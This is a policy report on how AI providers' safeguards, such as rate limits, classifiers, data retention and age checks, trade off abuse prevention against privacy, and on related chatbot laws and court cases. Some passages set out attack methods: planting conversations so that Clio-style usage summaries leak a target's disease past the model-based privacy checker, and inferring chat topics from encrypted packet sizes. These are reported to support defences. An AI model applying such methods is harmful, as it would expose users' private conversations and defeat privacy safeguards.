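Limits designed for abusers also affect honest users. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, starting on 28 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025), one limit would cover all models and another would cover Claude Opus 4, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours.

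Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that, based on usage at the time, the new limits would apply to less than 5 percent of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code, the company's programming tool, continuously in the background. One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, Anthropic also gave account sharing and reselling access as reasons for the limits.

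On the "Max 20x" plan, most users could expect 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 per week. A week has only 168 hours, so a person would need to run at least two sessions at once to use up the allowance. The limit for the more powerful Opus 4 was 24 to 40 hours, which a programmer using it eight hours a day could reach after three days.

Anthropic's 5 percent figure is the share of subscribers affected, not the false-positive rate. Anthropic hasn't published how many of those subscribers were breaking its rules, which is needed to calculate that rate.

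The other users who hit the limit, such as a programmer who leaves Claude running overnight, are false positives if the limit is meant to prevent resale, but not if it is meant to share scarce computing fairly. Anthropic gave both reasons, and capacity seems to have mattered a great deal, since the company later announced higher usage limits together with a deal for more computing from SpaceX. A provider that mixes the two purposes can defend almost any limit, because it can answer a complaint about one by citing the other.

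VentureBeat reported that many subscribers complained Anthropic was punishing heavy users for the actions of a few, though some thought the company had little choice. People who reached the weekly limit could buy more use at the standard business price, so legitimate users who reached it had to pay more but were not cut off. The limit also made reselling less profitable without Anthropic having to identify any resellers. A reseller who gets $20,000 worth of use out of a $200 plan can charge far less than Anthropic does, and a weekly limit reduces that advantage.

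#### Mistaken bans

A wrongful ban does more damage than a weekly limit. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts per week and removes whole networks at once. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts in a week and 1 percent of the bans were mistaken, 100 people would wrongly lose their accounts.

On 8 November 2026, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. According to 机器之心, most of the complaints concerned unusual accounts, such as those shared by several people, bought in a country with lower prices or bought with a student discount. Some people said they had only used the free version to read research papers. OpenAI had not confirmed a wave of bans at that point, and people who resell access have an obvious reason to deny doing so. But the complaints are consistent with the weakness of network bans, since a student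 who buys a cheap shared account may have the same payment details or connection as a distiller.

Errors by content-aware safeguards can have equally bad results. 机器之心 also describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did some reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A weekly limit would have reset within seven days, and people who lose an account also lose access to their saved conversations and unfinished projects.

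How the provider responds therefore matters more to the person affected than the kind of safeguard. Providers could reduce the damage from both kinds by slowing down a suspicious account or questioning its owner before closing it, although this would give someone who really is distilling the model more time.

### What the reports leave out

Providers can report only the abuse they detect. If a company describes ten campaigns one year and twenty the next, abuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. The same bias affects the signals of abuse that providers report. Shared payment cards turn up often in successful investigations partly because distillers who use a separate card for every account are harder to catch.

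Companies then select from what they detect. In a June 2026 study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned over a year. It said it chose these from a larger set of bans because they contained enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who left little trace were less likely to be included, so we can't infer from the study what a typical abuser does.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of it involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away. But attackers also had little time to use Fable 5, which came out only in June, and some may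 have used it without Anthropic noticing.

A provider could estimate how many abusive accounts it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose it finds 60 abusive accounts through payment records and 50 by checking prompts, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The payment check found 30 of the prompt check's 50 accounts, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all abusive accounts, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. The two lists contain 80 different accounts, so the provider missed about 20.

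Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two methods' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because a careful attacker will try to hide from both. The true total would then be higher than the estimate. The estimate would still be useful as a minimum, but Anthropic's February report doesn't give the number of accounts each of its methods found.

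Each company also sees only its own service, as Anthropic acknowledges about the espionage campaign. A fall in abuse of Claude could therefore mean that attackers had moved to another model. Providers often can't tell how much harm the abuse did, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence campaign in which some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that published them mattered more than the use of AI. Two users who send the same prompts at the same volume can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

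#### The companies' interests

AI companies have a commercial interest in publicizing distillation, because it helps their competitors sell similar models for less. In its February report, Anthropic also argues for restrictions on chip exports to China. It says that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends heavily on copying American models, and so doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls.

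Anthropic's own figures support this argument better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Thirteen million exchanges could plausibly have made a large difference to MiniMax. DeepSeek's 150,000 explain much less of its progress, although a few good reasoning examples can help a lot late in training, and DeepSeek may have collected more exchanges that Anthropic didn't find.

The companies also disagree about who is in danger. Anthropic warns that copied models will lack safeguards against uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to The Hacker News, Google says that distillation doesn't usually threaten ordinary users and mainly puts model developers at risk. Both can be right, since Google was writing about the security of its service and Anthropic about what others might do with a copied model. But if Google's view holds in most cases, many of the bans protect a business more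 than the public.

Outsiders can't easily check who was responsible. Anthropic says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it hasn't published the data. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for the core of the July campaign, but Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence.

The US agencies' advisory adds official support, but it contains an error of its own. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake makes it harder to accept the rest of the list without supporting evidence.

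None of these reports compares the amount of abuse before and after a limit. OpenAI says it aims to make distillers collect less, pay more and work more slowly. Outsiders could check part of this without the company's records by tracking the prices resellers charge for access to Claude and ChatGPT. If bans and limits made accounts harder to get and keep, resold access should become more expensive relative to the official price. If it stayed cheap, the thousands of weekly bans would be only a minor expense for resellers.

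## Measurements of what each kind reveals about users

Anthropic found the distillation campaigns partly by comparing payment methods, IP addresses and the timing of requests. A company can make such comparisons only if it collects the same details about its honest customers. The records used to enforce even a simple limit can therefore reveal more about users than people expect, which counts against the common view that content-blind safeguards are private and content-aware ones are not.

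### Scoring, storage and human review

Software can score a message without storing it. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier that developers can call from their own software. According to OpenAI, the service keeps neither the text nor an abuse-monitoring log. The developer gets the scores and decides what to do with them.

*SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey of moderation on encrypted services, classifies designs by who learns the result. A spam filter on the recipient's phone has full "client privacy" because it moves junk to a folder without informing the company. A filter that reports matches to the company has only partial client privacy, even if the company learns nothing about other messages. Most chatbot safeguards offer even less, because the provider gets the result and usually holds the text too.

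How long it holds the text varies. These time limits come from OpenAI's documentation for businesses, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for its Gemini app as of 2025.

| Conversation | What the company keeps | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business use, default setting | Prompts, answers and classifier results | 30 days |
| Claude, personal account, deleted by the user | Prompts and answers | 30 days after deletion |
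| Claude, personal account, flagged as a violation | Prompts and answers | 2 years |
| The same flagged conversation | Classifier scores | 7 years |
| Gemini, chosen for human review | Prompts and answers, separated from the account | 3 years |

With limits like these, a false positive reduces the user's privacy even if the chatbot answers normally. The hypothetical service with 10 million conversations per day wrongly flags about 5,000 of them. If it kept flagged conversations for two years, it would eventually hold about 3.65 million harmless ones and fewer than 7,000 harmful ones. If it kept scores for seven years, it would hold nearly 13 million mistaken scores.

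Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its strongest models to be stored for 30 days, including those of most business customers whose agreements had previously ruled out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated jailbreak attempts and state espionage as examples of misuse that may show up only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

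OpenAI chose a different method, which it calls Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated software compares related conversations while the text stays on the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

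This scheme could detect patterns with much less exposure than a 30-day store that staff can open, but it has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse so that staff can review them, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, then keep and read the conversations its classifiers flag. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the scheme doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans.

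Preventing staff from reading conversations also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals and software updates among the difficulties with such designs. If OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation, they can't tell whether a drug company was doing ordinary toxicology until the company shares the text. An update could change what the software reports, so customers also need a way to check which version is running.

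Metadata often gets weaker protection than text. OpenAI lets eligible businesses choose the region where it stores their content, but not their account details and usage statistics. A German hospital could keep its prompts in Europe while OpenAI stored its employees' account profiles elsewhere.

### Reading conversations to publish totals

Some content analysis looks for overall patterns instead of individual offenders. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It has four steps:

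1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger Claude model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

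The automated checker found details that could identify a person or small group in about 10 percent of a sample of 5,000 original conversations. The share fell to about 1.5 percent after the first step and to zero in the final descriptions. The checker had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples, but Anthropic had made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional details such as names and addresses, which are easier to recognise than a combination of ordinary facts that points to one person.

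Clio was also fairly accurate about content. Human reviewers judged 96 percent of 200 summaries correct. It assigned 94 percent of artificial conversations with known topics to the right broad category, but only 84 percent when the topics were harmful ones, which matter most to a safety team.

Anthropic has used Clio for research and to catch abuse. With it, the company found and banned a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. To act on such a finding, Anthropic must be able to trace it to the accounts, so a small number of authorised staff can open the individual records behind a group.

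The later research shows how much a model can infer from raw text. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and inferred the user's occupation in about 70 percent of them, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. Anthropic published only group results. It also checked Claude's classifications against automatic counts of changed lines, and more than 90 percent of the sessions that Claude had classified as writing or changing code had changed lines. A content-blind record would have been almost as informative as the transcript for identifying whether a session involved writing or changing code.

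#### Attempts to identify people

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and given each of three outside research groups its summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. But they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require much larger groups of conversations in future.

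The Imperial team worked from the published summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who also plants conversations to influence the summaries. They ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease.

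With Claude models running the system, the best attack named the right disease for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess made without the summaries. A more cautious attack gave an answer for 17 percent of targets, and every answer was correct. With a different company's models, the cautious attack gave an answer for 65 percent of targets and was almost always right. In a further test, the attack extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and the built-in checker flagged none of them. Its stated reason was often that age, gender and a common illness are not identifying, which is true of each fact separately.

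Larger samples gave much better protection. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack succeeded against only 2 percent of targets when Claude models ran the system, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Random sampling should help further. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000 and the attacker needs about 50 planted ones in the sample, the attacker would have to send Claude about 50,000 conversations. The study would still have only a 0.1 percent chance of including the target's conversation.

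Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it publishes a study's dates only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the design in advance, and that malicious groups already send Claude huge numbers of messages. The distillation campaigns support the claim about volume, but sending more messages doesn't make a study more likely to include a particular person. The risk to any one user therefore seems very small. The same experiments are strong evidence against relying on a model to certify that a summary is safe to publish.

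Adding random noise to the summaries mathematically limits what they can reveal about any one conversation. In a test of such a system with Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100 to 48 percent at the stronger of two settings. The noise also makes the summaries less useful for research.

### Topics revealed by encrypted traffic

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, and encryption doesn't hide their sizes or timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi, could use this information to identify a topic.

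The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and times alone, then tested them on versions of the question not used in training. On a measure where 100 percent means perfect separation of the two groups, the best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the models. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models were between 71 and 84 percent.

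A real observer would be looking for a rare topic among a great many others. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one, the observer could pick out 5 to 20 percent of the relevant ones from those 17 models without any false alarms. The test was too small to establish this. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026 percent. With a detection rate of 20 percent, the share of correct flags would then be:

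0.2 / (0.2 + 0.00026 × 10,000) ≈ 7 percent

The observer might therefore be right every time or wrong more than nine times in ten. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results conservatively. They tested only one topic and single questions, in controlled conditions. But their classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer who watched the same person for months would have many conversations to analyze.

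After the researchers warned the companies, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of filler to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets had similar effects on another version of the same model. McDonald and Bar Or think the filler probably removes the practical risk from current methods, but no fix gave complete protection.

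A rate limit doesn't need the size and time of every packet, so these results don't show that rate limits reveal topics. A limit on tokens does need the length of each answer, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which length alone gave clues to details such as the target language of a translation. But a provider can enforce the limit without storing each length, because a token bucket needs only two changing numbers per account, the permits left and the time of the last update. The limit works without detailed logs, although they help to investigate abuse.

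### Limits per person need identity

A limit per account can work with only an account number. A limit per person needs phone numbers, payment cards or device details to link accounts, and a limit for teenagers needs users' ages. OpenAI predicts age partly from the hours when people are active, so a rule that ignores what teenagers write can still depend on a profile of every user's habits.

Estimating age from a photograph seems less intrusive than asking for a document, but it is imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation of six programs, NIST found that the average error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. Errors were usually larger for women.

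An average error of three years is a serious problem near a legal boundary. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, the program would estimate about 30 percent of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older. If a service required an estimated age of at least 25, only about 1 percent of 16-year-olds would pass, but about 78 percent of 22-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age some other way. These figures are rough because real errors also depend on the person's age and the quality of the picture.

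The other way is usually an identity document. It gives an exact age if it is genuine and belongs to the user, but it also reveals a name, a face and often an address. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer-service system run by an outside company and may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The photographs had been collected because users sent them to appeal decisions about their age under a content-blind rule.

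Quick deletion limits such a leak but doesn't prevent one. If 10,000 people per day submitted documents and the checking company deleted each after seven days, an intruder could still find 70,000. If the company kept them for a year, the intruder could find 3.65 million. A service can also avoid receiving the documents itself by having another company check them, as OpenAI does with Persona, but its users then have to trust a second company.

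### What a cloud company can infer from a computing job

A compute threshold requires no information about the people who will use a model, but it can expose a developer's plans. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies already have most of the data they would need to estimate how much compute a customer's job has used and whether it is large-scale training or the everyday running of a finished model. They would not need to see the job's code or training text.

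The cloud company makes the first estimate from chip-hours, using the same calculation that Heim and Koessler used for the A100 chip. It has to guess how efficiently the customer uses the chips, so a job that seems to have passed the European threshold could be below it.

Power and network traffic help distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips that train one large model exchange data constantly and work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together for weeks. Chips that run a finished model usually work in smaller groups on separate requests, and demand varies with the time of day users are active. A customer could blur these patterns by running unneeded computation, but would have to pay for it. The patterns also reveal little about what a model is learning, because a model of proteins could produce a similar record to a model of the weather.

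The information is still commercially sensitive. Google and Microsoft rent out chips and develop their own models, so they could learn when a competitor was training a new model and roughly how large the run was. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking only whether a job had passed the threshold, instead of collecting a detailed record of power and traffic.

### The four examples compared

| Safeguard | Data it needs | Data the company keeps | Worst likely exposure |
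|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Account and number of requests or tokens | A current count, plus longer logs to catch account splitting | When a person was active, and which accounts, cards and devices are theirs |
| Session cap for teenagers | Account, minutes of use and age | A running total and an age group, plus any documents awaiting deletion | Identity documents and photographs of faces |
| Compute threshold | Customer, number and type of chips, hours | A total for each training run | A developer's unannounced plans |
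| Classifier | The full text | Possibly nothing, but often flagged conversations and scores | Private conversations linked to a name, many of them flagged by mistake |

A typical rate limit is more private than a typical classifier, as is commonly assumed, because for most people a leak of their conversations would be worse than a leak of their request times. But a session cap that requires a passport is less private than a classifier that blocks a message and stores nothing.

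## Laws and court rulings on time limits and content rules

Most of the new chatbot laws require both content-blind and content-aware safeguards. An American company can set whatever limits it likes on its own service, but limits that a government imposes must comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most useful court cases so far concern social media time limits and feeds.

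### Chatbot laws in the United States

New York passed the first state law specifically on chatbots in 2025, as part of its budget. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, companies that offer AI companions in New York must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is a content-aware safeguard. The law also includes a content-blind safeguard, requiring companies to tell users at least every three hours of continued conversation that they aren't talking to a human.

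California's SB 243, passed later that year, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol that prevents them from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot can't produce sexually explicit material for them and must remind them every three hours to take a break.

Few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours straight, so a three-hour reminder would rarely appear there, while a suicide protocol applies from the first message. The reminder matters more on companion apps, which some teenagers reportedly use for much longer. The duty to remind also depends on the company knowing a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

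By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and legislators in 34 states had introduced about 100 bills that year. At least seven states based proposals on SB 243. A typical bill imposes mostly content-aware duties. It requires regular notices that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users in crisis, and limits on sexual content for minors, and it prohibits chatbots from posing as doctors or other licensed professionals.

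JCOTS warns that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, that no technical agency exists to clarify them, and that state attorneys general have few staff to enforce them. These problems affect content-aware duties much more than content-blind ones. An investigator can check a three-hour reminder by chatting for three hours, but would need many test conversations to judge whether a company makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

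Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS published its report in August. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require the reminder at the same interval but would stop states from passing laws on the same matters. If it became law, a state probably could not require a reminder after one hour.

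### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules for "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use to any user who shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. This is an unusual combination of the two kinds of safeguard, because the timed reminders depend on a judgement about the user's behaviour.

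Suppose two adults each chat for five hours without stopping. One is writing a novel, and the other relies on the chatbot for all their company. If the provider judges both correctly, only the second person gets reminders, after two and four hours, whereas a plain two-hour rule would interrupt both.

Having the provider judge who is dependent avoids some unnecessary reminders, but a dependent person the provider fails to notice gets no reminder, however long they chat. The provider must also monitor people's behaviour, and possibly their messages, for signs of dependence. That is a serious drawback when the benefit is that a novelist avoids two reminders, though the same design would make more sense for a hard limit.

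The rules for minors are stricter. Providers must identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and periodic reminders that they are talking to an AI. No minor may have a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other service of this kind. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use and block particular characters.

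Content rules apply to adults too. Providers may not generate content that encourages suicide, manipulate users emotionally, or cater to them so much that they become dependent. If a provider detects a risk of suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

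### Content-based and content-neutral laws

American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message, since a government could use such laws to suppress ideas it dislikes. These "content-based" laws normally face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

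Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a "content-neutral" law, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night. The law must serve an important government interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

Two Supreme Court cases show the difference between content-based and content-neutral laws. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a town required permits for outdoor signs but exempted some types, including political ones. The Court held that the rule was content-based, even though it treated all political opinions equally. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, a state kept most people off the sidewalk near abortion clinics. The Court held that this law was content-neutral, because a person could break it by standing there in silence.

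A law is content-neutral if it doesn't single out speech for its content, and a safeguard is content-blind if content plays no part in triggering it. A law that shut down every chatbot at 11 p.m. would be content-neutral, and the shutdown would be content-blind. If the law applied only to chatbots that discuss politics, the shutdown would still be content-blind because a clock would trigger it, but the law would be content-based.

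Rules about suicide or sexual content are content-based. Some are easier to defend in court because the First Amendment gives little or no protection to a few categories of speech, including fraud, incitement and material that is obscene for minors. Discussion of suicide is not one of those categories.

A break reminder can raise a content problem because a law requiring one dictates what a company says. Courts often treat compelled messages as content-based, but they are more lenient about factual, uncontroversial information on a product. "You are talking to an AI" fits that exception better than "You should take a break", which is advice. California's AB 56 goes further by requiring a contested claim about health. According to the National Law Review, social media platforms must show mental health warnings to minors whose time on the platform passes certain thresholds.

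### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia's SB 854, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2025, requires social media platforms to determine which users are under 16 and limit them to one hour per day. A parent can raise or lower the limit. The state says that teenagers average nearly five hours per day on social media. Because the limit applies separately to each service, a teenager could still spend five hours per day by using five apps for an hour each.

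NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, challenged the law. In February 2026, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against NetChoice's members (*NetChoice v. Jones*, 2026). She concluded that NetChoice will probably win, but her ruling is not a final judgment.

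The main problem was the law's definition of a social media platform. It excludes interactive games and services that consist primarily of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or material chosen by the provider. Officials therefore have to look at what a service offers to know whether the time limit applies. Giles held that this made the law content-based.

The state argued that children could spend their hour on anything they liked, and that the difference between users' posts and a provider's own programmes was one of form. It also said binge-watching the children's cartoon *Bluey* was less dangerous to mental health than "doomscrolling on Instagram". Giles took this comparison as evidence that the legislature preferred one kind of content to another.

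Giles accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest in protecting children, but she thought the law restricted too much speech. Adults would have to prove their age to use a covered platform. A child would need a parent's permission to watch a church service of more than an hour on YouTube, but not to watch a similar programme on a streaming service. She suggested that parents could restrict access to phones, and that the state could advertise existing parental controls.

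Virginia answered that parents weren't using those controls. Giles replied that the issue was whether a less restrictive alternative existed, not whether SB 854 would work. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because under the precedent she cites, the alternative must serve the government's purpose, and a control that most parents ignore may not.

Giles added that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, partly because it exempts games. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, so a law against addictive technology is incomplete if it leaves out games.

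Removing the exemptions would eliminate that inconsistency and the distinctions between topics. But the law would then restrict more speech, including children's access to news, and adults would still have to prove their age. A court might therefore apply the more lenient test to a broader law and still find that it fails.

#### Defaults and parents' decisions

The Virginia Attorney General's *Opening Brief of Appellant* (2026) describes the law as a default setting, not a ban. A child gets at least an hour on every platform, and longer if a parent agrees. The state says companies make parental controls hard to find and use, and that a strict default would give them a reason to improve those controls. It also says that the exemptions depend on how services function, and that NetChoice provided no evidence of how the law would work in practice.

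The brief also cites TikTok's existing 60-minute daily default for young users. That default shows that such a limit is technically practical, but NetChoice can also use it as an example of a voluntary alternative.

Giles had already considered the argument about parents. The state compared SB 854 with a law that required concert promoters to turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to attend. She said the concert law enforces a decision parents have made, whereas SB 854 makes parents overrule a decision by the state. By that reasoning, a law requiring chatbots to offer quiet hours that parents could switch on would be legally much safer than one that switched them on for every child.

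In August 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, voted two to one against letting the state enforce the law during its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). The court heard arguments in late October. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that one judge complained of a "big brother atmosphere" and seemed inclined to keep the law blocked. The appeal was still undecided in early December.

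### California's limit on personalised feeds

California's SB 976 also has a one-hour default, but it applies to "addictive feeds" rather than whole platforms. These feeds use information about a person to choose which other users' posts to show. A platform needs a parent's consent to give a minor such a feed. The law, as published on FindLaw, also requires a setting that limits a child to one hour of these feeds per day unless a parent changes it. After that hour, the child can still use parts of the platform that aren't personalised.

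NetChoice also challenged this law, SB 976, which exempts websites where users interact only to buy and sell or to review products. Nelson (2025) wrote the opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. The court called it a close question whether this exemption made the whole law content-based, but held that it did not, because the Supreme Court treats rules about commercial solicitation as neutral.

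The court upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default. That rule is content-neutral because it restricts who can see a post, not what the post can contain. The court blocked a rule against showing minors the number of "likes" on a post. Software can hide that number without interpreting anything, so the safeguard is content-blind, but the rule is content-based because it prohibits platforms from communicating a particular fact.

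Nelson did not decide whether the feeds themselves are protected speech. An algorithm that carries out a company's editorial choices is probably protected, but one that only gives people what they seem to want probably isn't. The court would have needed evidence about each company's algorithm, which NetChoice couldn't supply on behalf of all its members.

Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the feed rules, including the one-hour default, because the companies had not shown the rules were likely to violate their First Amendment rights (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, quotes the order as comparing the algorithms to "a mirror", because they use people's own characteristics and history to predict what will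 keep them engaged.

In the NetChoice case, the California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* (2025) also argued that SB 976 should face intermediate scrutiny at most, and that the feed rules would survive any level of scrutiny. Critics think Davila gave the companies too little protection. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) objects that the ruling also makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they seem to enjoy.

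Later in August, Davila also refused to block the rules while the companies appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. Until the end of 2026, the feed rules apply only to users whom a platform knows to be minors. From January 2027, a platform must apply them to everyone it hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult.

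| Rule for minors | How the court saw it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: one hour per platform | Content-based | Blocked for NetChoice's members, appeal pending |
| California: one hour of personalised feeds | Feeds not shown to be protected speech | Enforceable, appeal pending |
| California: private accounts | Content-neutral | Enforceable |
| California: hidden "like" counts | Content-based | Blocked |

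The two one-hour defaults have had opposite results in court, partly because the laws are drafted differently and partly because the judges approached them differently. Giles assumed that limiting a platform limits speech and decided the case from the text of the law. Davila examined particular algorithms and concluded that they weren't expressive. If the Ninth Circuit finds that they are, California will have to defend its one-hour default under one of the two levels of scrutiny.

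Other appeals courts have recently favoured the states. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026. In *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis), Mike Masnick criticises that decision for repeating alarming claims about social media without the opposing evidence. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its restrictions in October, and Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports a similar result for Georgia.

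These laws restrict children's access to social media rather than the time they spend on it, so they are indirect evidence about time limits. Florida's law is the most relevant because it defines a platform partly by how much children use it. One condition is that at least 10 percent of daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more per day on the service. Other conditions concern features such as endless scrolling. An official can apply these tests without deciding whether a service is mainly about news or sport.

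### Design features instead of content

JCOTS recommends that Virginia reintroduce chatbot legislation and target design features instead of content. Some of its options are content-blind, such as a break reminder every two hours for all users and a usage summary at the end of each session. Others would make chatbots less flattering by default, stop them from imitating empathy, and keep them out of romantic conversations unless the user chooses otherwise.

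Those last options concern what a chatbot says, even if JCOTS calls them design features. Somebody has to interpret a chatbot's answers to decide whether they flatter the user. A court that thinks a ban on "like" counts is content-based could easily take the same view of a ban on simulated empathy. The litigation therefore supports the advice much more for time limits and account settings than for how a chatbot talks to users.

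Much depends on whether a chatbot's answers are speech, which JCOTS notes is disputed. It adds that users may also have a right to receive the answers. Davila's reasoning about feeds would be hard to extend to chatbots, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot composes new text. Developers also give their systems detailed rules about what to say, as Anthropic does with the written lists behind its classifiers. Under Nelson's test, such human direction makes protection more likely, so a company's own content-aware safeguards could strengthen its case against content-aware safeguards imposed by a state.

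Exemptions are a more immediate problem. State chatbot laws commonly exempt customer service bots, office tools and video game characters. If a court followed Giles, exemptions based on subject could make even a break reminder requirement content-based. Nelson's opinion is more lenient, at least for commercial services, but it doesn't bind courts in Virginia.

JCOTS suggests exempting services on other grounds, such as a risk assessment or a built-in restriction. Options include exempting chatbots that limit continuous use to three hours, or those that keep no memory between conversations. An official could check either restriction without examining what the chatbot talks about, which should make the law easier to defend.

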